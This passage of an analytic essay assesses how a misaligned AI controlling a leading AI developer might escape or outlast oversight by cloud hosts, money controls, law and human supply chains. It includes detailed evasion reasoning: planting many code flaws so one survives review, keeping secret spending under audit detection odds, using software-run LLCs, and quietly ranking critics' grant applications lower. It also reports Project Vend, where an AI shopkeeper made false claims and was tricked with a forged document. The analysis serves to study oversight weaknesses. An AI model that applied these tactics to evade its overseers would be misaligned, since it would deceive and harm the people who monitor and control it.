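Four days after the September ruling, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

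Anthropic's signature is a sign of the state's strength, since the company came to the White House while still fighting the government in court. But the accord's terms suggest that power lies with the developers. The government had just spent seven months forcing one developer off its military networks and had plenty of means to demand more, yet it let all of them police themselves. It may not want to slow down companies on which it expects to rely. Another explanation is that Trump dislikes regulation, and the accord alone doesn't show which is true.

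On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). As director, Clayton has access to secret information about foreign AI projects and to people whose job is to look for hidden purposes. He also oversees agencies that have been using developers' models since 2024. If one of those models were slanting its answers, some of the reports he receives could be slanted too.

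## Whether cloud hosts would spread a captured developer's reach or limit it

The cloud hosts that rent machines to developers also resell the developers' models to their own customers. They could therefore spread a captured developer's AI to thousands of organisations, but they could also switch it off.

### What Anthropic rents

Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shows how large these arrangements have become. The company filed it with the American financial regulator on 26 October. Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable hosting and computing commitments at the end of 2025, and its long-term commitments passed $417 billion early in 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The 10 November update gives $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure,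 according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

About $213.8 billion of that sum is in contracts that depend on conditions or that a party could end, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). But The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that the total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under deals with no fixed amount.

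Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out the terms of each contract. The table below covers the five largest with stated amounts. The Google figure is the newer one from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The yearly cost is each contract's total divided by its term in years, except for SpaceXAI's, which is the full monthly rate times twelve.

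| Supplier | Total | Term | Cost per year | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | $37bn | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | $32bn | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $17bn | Google breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11bn | Amazon breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
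| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | $7bn | Microsoft breaks the contract and doesn't put it right, or fails to deliver |

Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic, but those chips still need a data centre. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok models, competes directly with Anthropic. At full delivery, SpaceXAI would receive more than a third of the yearly spending in the table, and its contract is the easiest to end.

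OpenAI has also moved from one main host to several. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal to supply the company's compute. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. It expects to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion building plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

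### Supplier, shareholder and shop

Amazon and Google rent compute to Anthropic, own part of it and sell its models. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The host bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Reuters calculates that the hosts' fee was about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025.

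Hindustan Times puts Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9% and Google's at 6.6% or more. Anthropic listed on 19 November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Google and Microsoft also bought shares privately at the time, The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports. At that valuation, Amazon's 9% would be worth about $180 billion and Google's 6.6% about $130 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon's stake gives it no votes or board seat, so its hold over Anthropic comes from the contracts and the machines.

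All three hosts also sell their own AI models, or in Microsoft's case mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic warns investors that the hosts can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own products.

### Reaching a host's customers

A host's customers get Claude only if someone in their organisation chooses it, but that choice is easy when the billing, login and security approvals are already in place. Anthropic tells investors that this gives it a reach that would be "difficult for any single organization to directly replicate".

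Selling through a host can also reduce the developer's control. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Claude runs in accounts that Amazon controls, and Amazon says the companies whose models it offers can't see customers' prompts. A captured developer would be in much the same position there as with the Pentagon's classified copy, unable to interfere with the model after delivery.

The host's own engineers may be a more useful way in. In July 2025 Amazon launched Kiro, a coding tool that used Anthropic's models, and that November it steered its engineers towards Kiro and away from outside tools. If an engineer at a host asked such a tool to tidy up the program that decides which customers may open which files, the tool could leave a weakness in the new version. If reviewers missed it, the weakness would affect every customer of the host, including those who never bought the developer's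 AI. SolarWinds' customers were exposed in a similar way, through software they had good reason to trust.

The reviewers' chances depend on how often the AI tries. If they catch 90% of planted flaws, a single flaw gets through one time in ten. If the AI plants 20, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The reviewers would also catch about 18 of them, but these needn't look like sabotage, because large programs contain plenty of honest mistakes and the 18 would be spread over a year of work by thousands of engineers. A host would have a better chance of detecting the sabotage if it had a different developer's model review the code and recorded which tool had written each flaw.

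### Customers that hosts have cut off

A host can close a customer's accounts, disconnect its machines or turn off their power. Hosts have closed accounts quickly when they wanted to.

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its service just before midnight the next day. Over the previous weeks, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence, and it argued that Parler couldn't keep such material off its site, as the contract required. Parler sued on 11 January, claiming it was entitled to 30 days' notice. On 21 January a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order Amazon to restore the service. The contract allowed Amazon to suspend a customer in breach immediately, and Parler had not denied being in breach. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another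 host.

In December 2010, Amazon dropped WikiLeaks as a hosting customer about a day after a senator's staff asked why it was hosting leaked diplomatic cables. Amazon denied acting because of the inquiry and cited its rule that customers must own the rights to what they publish. WikiLeaks moved to other hosts almost immediately.

Both customers had published the offending material. A case at Microsoft was closer to what the host of a captured developer would face, because the customer's activity was secret. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, using a system in operation since 2022. Microsoft opened a review and turned off some of the unit's storage and AI services on 25 September, seven weeks after the report. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had worked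 from its own business records and had not looked at the customer's files. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources knew things that Microsoft's privacy commitments had kept it from finding out. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article.

Musk has claimed a wider power over Anthropic. In posts that Willison quotes, he wrote that he had agreed to lease the company a data centre after spending time with its senior staff, and that SpaceX could reclaim the compute. Fortune (2026) reports that this would apply if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release about the deal did not include this clause, and Musk did not explain in his post who would decide whether harm had occurred.

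SpaceX could end the contract without any such clause. The passage of its prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes lets either party leave on 90 days' notice. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, though The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that the prospectus didn't mention six months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* explains the figure as three initial months plus the notice period. Ninety days' notice suits the end of a commercial contract, but it would give a hostile AI three months to move, when Parler had a little over a day.

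### What a host can see

A host knows how much electricity a customer's machines use, how much data goes in and out, which accounts are active and whether the bills are paid. It normally doesn't know what the machines are calculating, and its customers pay partly for that privacy.

A cloud host could learn little about a secret project from a developer's total spending. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and its own use of Claude. A secret project that used 1% of that internal share would have taken about $59 million of compute in six months. It would have looked like more research to the host, and Anthropic would have paid the bill in full.

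A host is more likely to notice activity that reaches outside its own network. If agents attack other companies' computers from that network, the victims complain to the host, and hosts already have staff who handle such complaints. A captured developer's AI that only advised officials and slanted research would prompt no such complaints. Hosts are therefore more useful against an AI like Sable, which escapes and attacks, than against one like Agent-5, which waits.

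Hosts' security staff might also use the captured developer's model. If they sort complaints with a tool built on it, the tool could rank complaints about that developer last. Sorting them with another developer's model would be easy, but the host would have to think of it beforehand.

### The price of cutting off a good customer

Parler was a small customer, whereas Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, a little under a tenth of the 2025 revenue of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon could bear losing those payments, but it also owns shares in Anthropic. If a suspension halved Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose about $90 billion on its stake, or about eight years of the minimum payments.

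SpaceX depends on Anthropic much more. IBTimes UK, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic supplied about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google now brings in more than half of SpaceX's income, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

These sums would matter most while the evidence was doubtful. A host that was sure misaligned AI had captured Anthropic would gain little by waiting, because it would expect the shares to collapse anyway. But a host that thought there was only a 5% chance would risk $90 billion by acting on a suspicion that was probably wrong. Amazon could also lose Anthropic's minimum payments, which Anthropic can escape only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to put it right. A mistaken suspension might be such a breach, but a pause that Amazon reversed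 after a few days would be much safer, because Amazon would have put the matter right.

While compute is scarce, a cloud host loses less by dropping a developer, because it can rent the machines to another customer or use them itself. Musk has said that SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable "off-ramp" but might need the compute back if supplies became very tight, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If there were a glut of compute, SpaceX would find it much harder to give up Anthropic as a customer.

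Competition also favours suspension. SpaceX and Google would both benefit if a leading competitor stopped work, so they have less reason to ignore a warning than a host that doesn't compete with its customer. But a captured developer's lawyers would use that motive to argue in court that the host was trying to destroy a rival, and Anthropic's ties to its hosts have already attracted the attention of competition regulators. The host would probably win if it had public evidence, as in Parler's case, but might not if it had only a few odd network records and a worried engineer's account.

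### Several hosts, several switches

A developer that spreads its work over several hosts gives more people a chance to notice something wrong, but leaves each host less able to stop it. Suppose there are five hosts, each with an independent 10% chance of discovering a hidden project. The chance that at least one discovers it is 41%. Suppose one host then raises the alarm, and each has an independent 70% chance of suspending service within a week. The chance that all five do so is only 17% (0.7⁵), and if any host doesn't, some copies keep running.

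Both figures are probably too harsh on the AI in one respect, because each host sees only part of the work and its chance of discovering the AI would fall as the number of hosts rose. But they are probably also too favourable, because once one host acted in public, the others would come under pressure to follow. Google removed Parler from its app store on 8 January 2021, Apple did the same the next day, and Amazon suspended it on the 10th.

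For ordinary business reasons, Anthropic has made it easier to move its work between suppliers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes software that spreads the company's workloads over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says the software reduces its dependence on any one supplier. If one host suspended service, a captured developer's AI could use the same software to keep running elsewhere, with less capacity.

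Replacing the lost capacity would be expensive but possible. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to Rijo. The company told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. A sudden loss of SpaceXAI or Google would therefore disrupt the company for months, possibly long enough for investigators to find out what had happened. It would not remove the AI, because the other hosts would still have copies.

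Anthropic is also trying to rely less on hosts that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies would provide the land and electricity and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic would lease the computing equipment. These companies could still cut the power, but they would see no cloud accounts, so they would have less information when deciding whether to do so.

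## Whether money, lobbying and legal standing could buy control

An AI can't own a building, open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. A captured developer's AI could do these things through the company, using the company's existing money, lawyers and good reputation, as long as the company's people kept signing what the AI gave them.

### What the law requires of humans

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a human being (a "natural person"), so an AI can't vote at a board meeting, but it can write the papers that directors read beforehand. The same law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, and it makes no exception for reports drafted by a model.

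The rule doesn't cover limited liability companies (LLCs), a simpler kind of firm that has members instead of shareholders and needs no board. Another company can manage an LLC. Large businesses routinely set up LLCs to hold property or run a project, so a finance department probably wouldn't question its AI model's recommendation to create one.

Legal scholars disagree about whether an LLC could operate without humans. From 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that someone could form an LLC, write into its founding agreement that it will do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resign as its only member. This would leave the software in control of a firm that could own property and go to court. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, largely accepted the argument in 2018, but warned that such firms would suit criminals and that states competing for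 company registrations would be slow to ban them. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that legislators never meant to allow a company with nobody in it and that courts wouldn't read the statutes that way. Under a widely copied model law, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, and part of the dispute is whether a founding agreement can override that rule.

A firm with no members would be of little use to a captured developer while the capture stayed secret, because the developer has thousands of employees who can sign documents. It could matter once the capture was discovered, because a judge who froze the developer's accounts might find that some of the money had gone to the firm, which would have no owner or director to summon. The judge could still order the firm's bank to hold the money.

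Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company director. Such laws ensure that anything an AI accumulates belongs to a person or company, whom a court can order to give it up. They don't restrict what a company does through its own staff, so they would hardly affect a captured developer until someone discovered the capture.

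### How much money a developer has

Anthropic's prospectus was the first full public account of a leading independent AI developer's finances. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, and earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. Only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a figure of $146.6 billion for the end of September, but this includes an available credit line.

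Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter and $33.24 billion over nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The net loss of about $104 billion over the same nine months was mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into its shares, and as the shares rose in value, it had to record a larger debt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion.

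The listing raised nearly as much again. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the public offering the largest share offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June.

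The September figure and the proceeds add up to about $264 billion, before subtracting the company's fourth-quarter spending. New York State's budget for the year to March 2026 was about $254 billion, and California's for 2025–26 was about $321 billion. Delaware, whose legislature decides who may sit on Anthropic's board, had an operating budget of about $6.6 billion.

A state collects taxes again the next year, though, while Anthropic has already promised its suppliers more than three times the money it holds. Its five largest compute contracts together average about $104 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year, which is $36 billion less than the contracts require, before the company paid its staff or anyone else. Understanding AI concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments.

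These promises limit the company's choices more than they would limit a misaligned AI. Such an AI would most want to buy compute, which the contracts already cover. It might need only a tiny fraction of the total for everything else. One-thousandth of $264 billion is $264 million, enough to pay about 1,300 people $200,000 each for a year.

### Who could take the money away

Anthropic's income depends on a small group of customers. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers, whom the company doesn't name, supplied about 25% of revenue in the nine months to September, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Financial Express reports that only about 250 customers brought in $10 million or more over the previous year. If one of the five demanded to know why an agent had opened certain files, the chief executive would probably deal with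 the customer personally, and a misaligned AI would have to satisfy both the customer and the chief executive.

Investors can also change their minds quickly. Anthropic was briefly valued at $2 trillion on its first day of trading, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.8 trillion, counting every share it may have to issue. In early November, after a fall in technology stocks, some prospective buyers had considered a valuation of $1.1 trillion. A developer can use highly valued shares to buy other companies and keep its staff, but a scandal could destroy much of that buying power in a day. Cash would keep its value, though a court could freeze it.

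The private sale gave some suppliers a stake in Anthropic's reputation. The buyers included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Nvidia planned to buy $10 billion of the shares. We noted earlier that a chip maker in Taiwan would be hard to win over. TSMC's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and it would still sell chips to Anthropic's competitors if Anthropic collapsed, so the stake probably wouldn't decide how it responded to a warning. But the stake does give TSMC one more reason to hope that the warning is false.

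Outsiders know much less about OpenAI, which doesn't plan to list its shares before 2027. The Paypers cites unnamed sources who told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion. If a misaligned AI captured an unlisted developer, fewer people would be able to notice odd spending.

### Lobbying and elections

Lobbying costs very little next to these sums. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. Developers could evidently afford far more, so something other than money must limit their spending on lobbying.

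One limit on lobbying is the supply of people whom officials already know. American lobbyists have to register and list their previous government jobs. One registration on AI issues with the Clerk of the House of Representatives names two former special assistants to the President and several former congressional aides, and its topics include AI safety, export controls, and permits for power generation and transmission. A captured developer could hire the same people, and they wouldn't need to know who had written their briefing notes. The public could learn from the form who they were and roughly what they were discussing, but not what they asked for.

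More money goes into elections. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on political advertising, provided they don't coordinate it with candidates. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million pledged. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours safeguards on AI. A captured developer that tried to buy an election would therefore face rich opponents, although it could outspend them. Anthropic's $20 million is less than a hundredth of 1% of the $264 billion.

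Money buys less political support for something voters already dislike. TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) reports that by August candidates from both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres. Nearly 8% of campaign video advertisements mentioned data centres, up from 1% a year earlier. In Ohio, an internal memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee warned that Senator Jon Husted could lose his seat over his record on them. The state gave data centres $2.5 billion in tax breaks between 2017 and 2024, and Husted was lieutenant governor for most of that time. Other politicians would have noticed that helping the industry had put him at risk.

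Political spending can also provoke the government. Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). TuttoTech lists the consequences the company fears, including investigations, harsher enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in government purchasing and staff visas.

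Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and just over two weeks later it had to send senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control (Fortune, 2026). The same week, the Pentagon, still in dispute with the company, said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

However, Anthropic was arguing for limits that the administration didn't want. A captured developer's AI could avoid such a conflict by spending money to support policies that officials already favoured, such as faster permits for power stations or a larger military AI budget. It would do best on questions that few voters follow, such as the wording of a clause on who may inspect a data centre, which a handful of congressional staff might settle.

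### When AI ran a shop

An AI with access to a company's money would still have to use it competently. Anthropic ran a modest test of this, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave in real businesses. For about a month in spring 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

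The shop lost money. The model, nicknamed Claudius, turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a staff discount although almost all its customers were staff. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For a day or so it also claimed to be a person who could deliver orders in a blazer and tie. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius.

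Results improved in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models had better tools for researching prices and tracking customers, and the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise Claudius, but this helped less than making Claudius follow a fixed procedure before it quoted a price. People could still exploit the system. When the Wall Street Journal let its reporters use a similar machine, they persuaded the AI to give away its inventory, partly by showing it a forged board document, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

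These experiments are poor evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are much more capable. They were also harder in one respect than running a captured developer, because Claudius had to make every commercial decision while customers competed to trick it. A developer already has accountants, buyers and sales staff who correct its AI's mistakes without knowing they are helping it. The weakness the reporters found would matter more if the AI tried to run a secret business, where it would have nobody to correct it and would deal with professional fraudsters.

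Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and Financial Express puts its revenue per employee over the previous year at more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million. Unless the company has hired accountants faster than other staff, each accountant has nearly five times as much revenue to track as a year ago.

### Purchases and persuasion

Money can directly buy chips, land, software, small companies and contractors' time, because the sellers care only about payment and don't need to share or know the AI's aims. The hidden 16-megawatt site that could run a million of the weaker agents described earlier would cost about $640 million, assuming a round $40 billion per gigawatt for the building and its chips. That is about a quarter of 1% of $264 billion.

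Hiding the payments would be harder than affording them. Suppose the AI split the $640 million into 1,280 false invoices of $500,000, and people carefully checked one invoice in a hundred and recognised a false one half the time. The chance that they would catch at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^1,280 ≈ 99.8%.

If the AI spent only $25 million, it would need 50 invoices and the chance would fall to about 22%. Buying an existing company wouldn't avoid the problem, because American law requires the parties to most deals above roughly $130 million to notify the competition authorities. Secret spending by a captured developer would therefore probably have to stay in the tens of millions, unless the AI also controlled the checks. The AI could spend much more if staff approved the project for what seemed a good business reason, but they would then know the site existed and could ask what it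 was for.

Votes, official decisions and the use of force are harder to buy, because somebody has to agree to provide them. Bribery is a poor way to get that agreement. If each official the AI tried to bribe had a 30% chance of reporting it, approaching five would lead to at least one report 83% of the time. Job offers, campaign money and useful advice are legal and cause less alarm, but the recipient can take them and still say no. Soldiers are even harder to buy, since a general who took a company's money would have to persuade his subordinates to follow him. A developer could hire armed guards, but not enough to hold off a state.

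Charity might be a better way to gain influence. Anthropic's seven founders hold about 10% of the company, a stake The Paypers values at roughly $150 billion at the offer price. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth about $120 billion at that price. The company also matches its employees' donations, which Nolan reports cost it $2 billion in one quarter. Some of this money could go to universities and research groups that examine AI developers.

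The AI would have no claim on any of this money. But donors with that much to give away would need help choosing among thousands of applicants, and they might well ask their company's AI. If it was misaligned, it could rank the most thorough critics of AI developers slightly below other good causes without anyone taking a bribe or breaking a law. American private foundations must publish the grants they make but don't have to publish the applications they turn down.

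## How long AI would need people to keep it running

Money could buy a captured developer's AI more chips, electricity and spare parts, but people would still have to produce and install them. Sceptics treat this dependence as a safeguard. Its strength depends on how quickly the AI would stop running if those people stopped working, and how many more years it would need them.

### What running AI takes

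A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity. Its batteries usually last only a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start, and the fuel on site commonly lasts a day or two. A loss of cooling would stop the data centre sooner, because AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat and would have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage if the pumps stopped. Losing other supplies would take longer to have an effect, because the data centre would still have the machines it already owns.

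| What AI needs | Who supplies it | How soon a complete loss would bite |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Technicians on site and often a water company | Minutes |
| Electricity | Power stations, grid operators, repair crews and fuel deliveries | A day or two, when the generators run dry |
| Repairs | Technicians and the manufacturers' engineers | Weeks or months for pumps and switches, longer for chips |
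| Replacement chips | Mostly TSMC, and the companies that make its machines | Growth stops within months; existing chips last for years |
| Memory | Mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The same, because every AI chip needs it |
| Mines and factories behind all of these | Millions of workers in many countries | Months or years, as stocks run out |

These times are rough and assume that nobody finds another source. A refusal by chip makers would take the longest to stop the AI, and how long depends on how often chips fail.

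### How fast the chips would fail

One public record comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 model. In 54 days on about 16,000 chips, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions. They put 148 down to faulty chips and another 72 to faults in the chips' memory. Those 220 faults come to about 1,490 a year, or roughly 9% of the chips. If 9% fail each year and nobody replaces them, the time until half are gone is

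ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.91 ≈ 7.3 years.

The 9% figure could be too high, since a restart may clear the fault behind an interruption. Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* counts every interruption in Meta's record, including software bugs, and estimates one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, half the chips would be gone in about four years. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. Its figures imply that chip and memory faults affect only about 3% of chips a year, assuming eight chips to a server, so half would still work after about 21 years. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many faults needing repair by the manufacturer. Without repairs, half of that hardware would be gone in 13 to 34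 months.

Much also depends on whether one failed chip disables its whole server. With eight chips in a server and a 9% annual failure rate, the chance that all eight survive a year is 0.91⁸, or about 47%. If one failure put the whole server out of use, half the servers would be gone in about 11 months. Engineers can often keep a damaged server doing some useful work, so the time to lose half the computing capacity probably lies between 11 months and seven years.

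Early hardware failures would matter little, because operators already plan for them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied a university system and projected that larger ones would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover chip failures. Software already moves work away from broken machines, and Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in 54 days. A data centre with power and cooling but no repair staff might therefore keep running for a good while, with fewer and fewer working chips. The AI could offset some of the loss by making its own software more efficient.

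Refusing to sell chips to an AI that still had competitors could seriously weaken it long before its machines wore out. Li estimates that the world's raw AI compute grew 2.6-fold in one year. At that rate, a developer that had 7% of the total and bought no more chips would have about 1% after two years, even if none of its chips failed.

### Supplies that are already short

Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the main kind of computer memory. Forecasters expect AI data centres to use about 70% of this year's supply, and Micron's chief executive expects supplies to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK Hynix had record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion, according to Ganglani (2026), *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do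 roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that the company has already signed long-term deals for more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that a new $13 billion plant won't open until 2030.

The shortage makes it harder for any developer to expand quickly, let alone secretly, because a large new order would delay another customer's. It also gives memory makers record profits from the companies they might one day need to cut off. SK Hynix also expects demand from robots and self-driving vehicles, so the machines that could free AI from human workers would compete with AI data centres for memory. Shortages in this industry can turn into gluts, though, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) identifies future overcapacity as a risk.

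TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, so a blockade or large earthquake there would stop most of the growth in AI hardware, regardless of people's views on misaligned AI.

Power for new sites is also scarce. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and a developer can do little with chips and a building until somebody connects the electricity. Officials who make such decisions can slow a captured developer without suspecting that it has been captured.

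### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

These shortages wouldn't matter to self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could maintain itself and grow with no human labour. In January 2026 Cotra proposed judging self-sufficiency by whether the AIs could go on multiplying without limit after a plague had killed everyone. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make silicon from it, etch the silicon into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough, because if people still maintained the power stations when the plague struck, the AIs might not be able to build robots in time to save the grid.

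Cotra thinks such AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In their joint magazine interview, Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that such AI will never exist.

Her case for the shorter date rests partly on the order in which AI might take over different kinds of work. In a 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she calls AI "adequate" in an industry once it can produce anything at all there without people. Farming is nowhere near this, because tractors would sit unused without farmers. She thinks AI research is close to it, and that within a few more years AI would do research better without people than with them. The resulting systems could learn physical jobs from far less data, and the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places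 and building enough machines for it to operate.

A captured developer could carry out the first part of that sequence inside its own offices, but not the second, because other companies own the mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra expects those companies to automate as fast as they can, since it would be cheaper, and AI companies to buy their way into any industry that is slow to automate. She doubts that regulation and habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect a much longer delay.

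### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Their first disagreement is about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots' brains are the main problem, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars, and brains are what AI companies are improving fastest. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so there is little data to train a robot on. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

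Lee concedes that poor hands might not matter if robots were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. He worries more about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot wouldn't be worth buying if worn-out motors sent it back to the factory every week.

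Whether robots could maintain their numbers without people depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose that building a robot takes 3,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining and the parts, and that repairs over its life take another 500. A robot that works for 10,000 hours before it wears out can make up for that labour and build about two more robots. If it lasts only 3,000 hours, it does less work than its construction and repairs require, and a population of such robots would shrink without human help.

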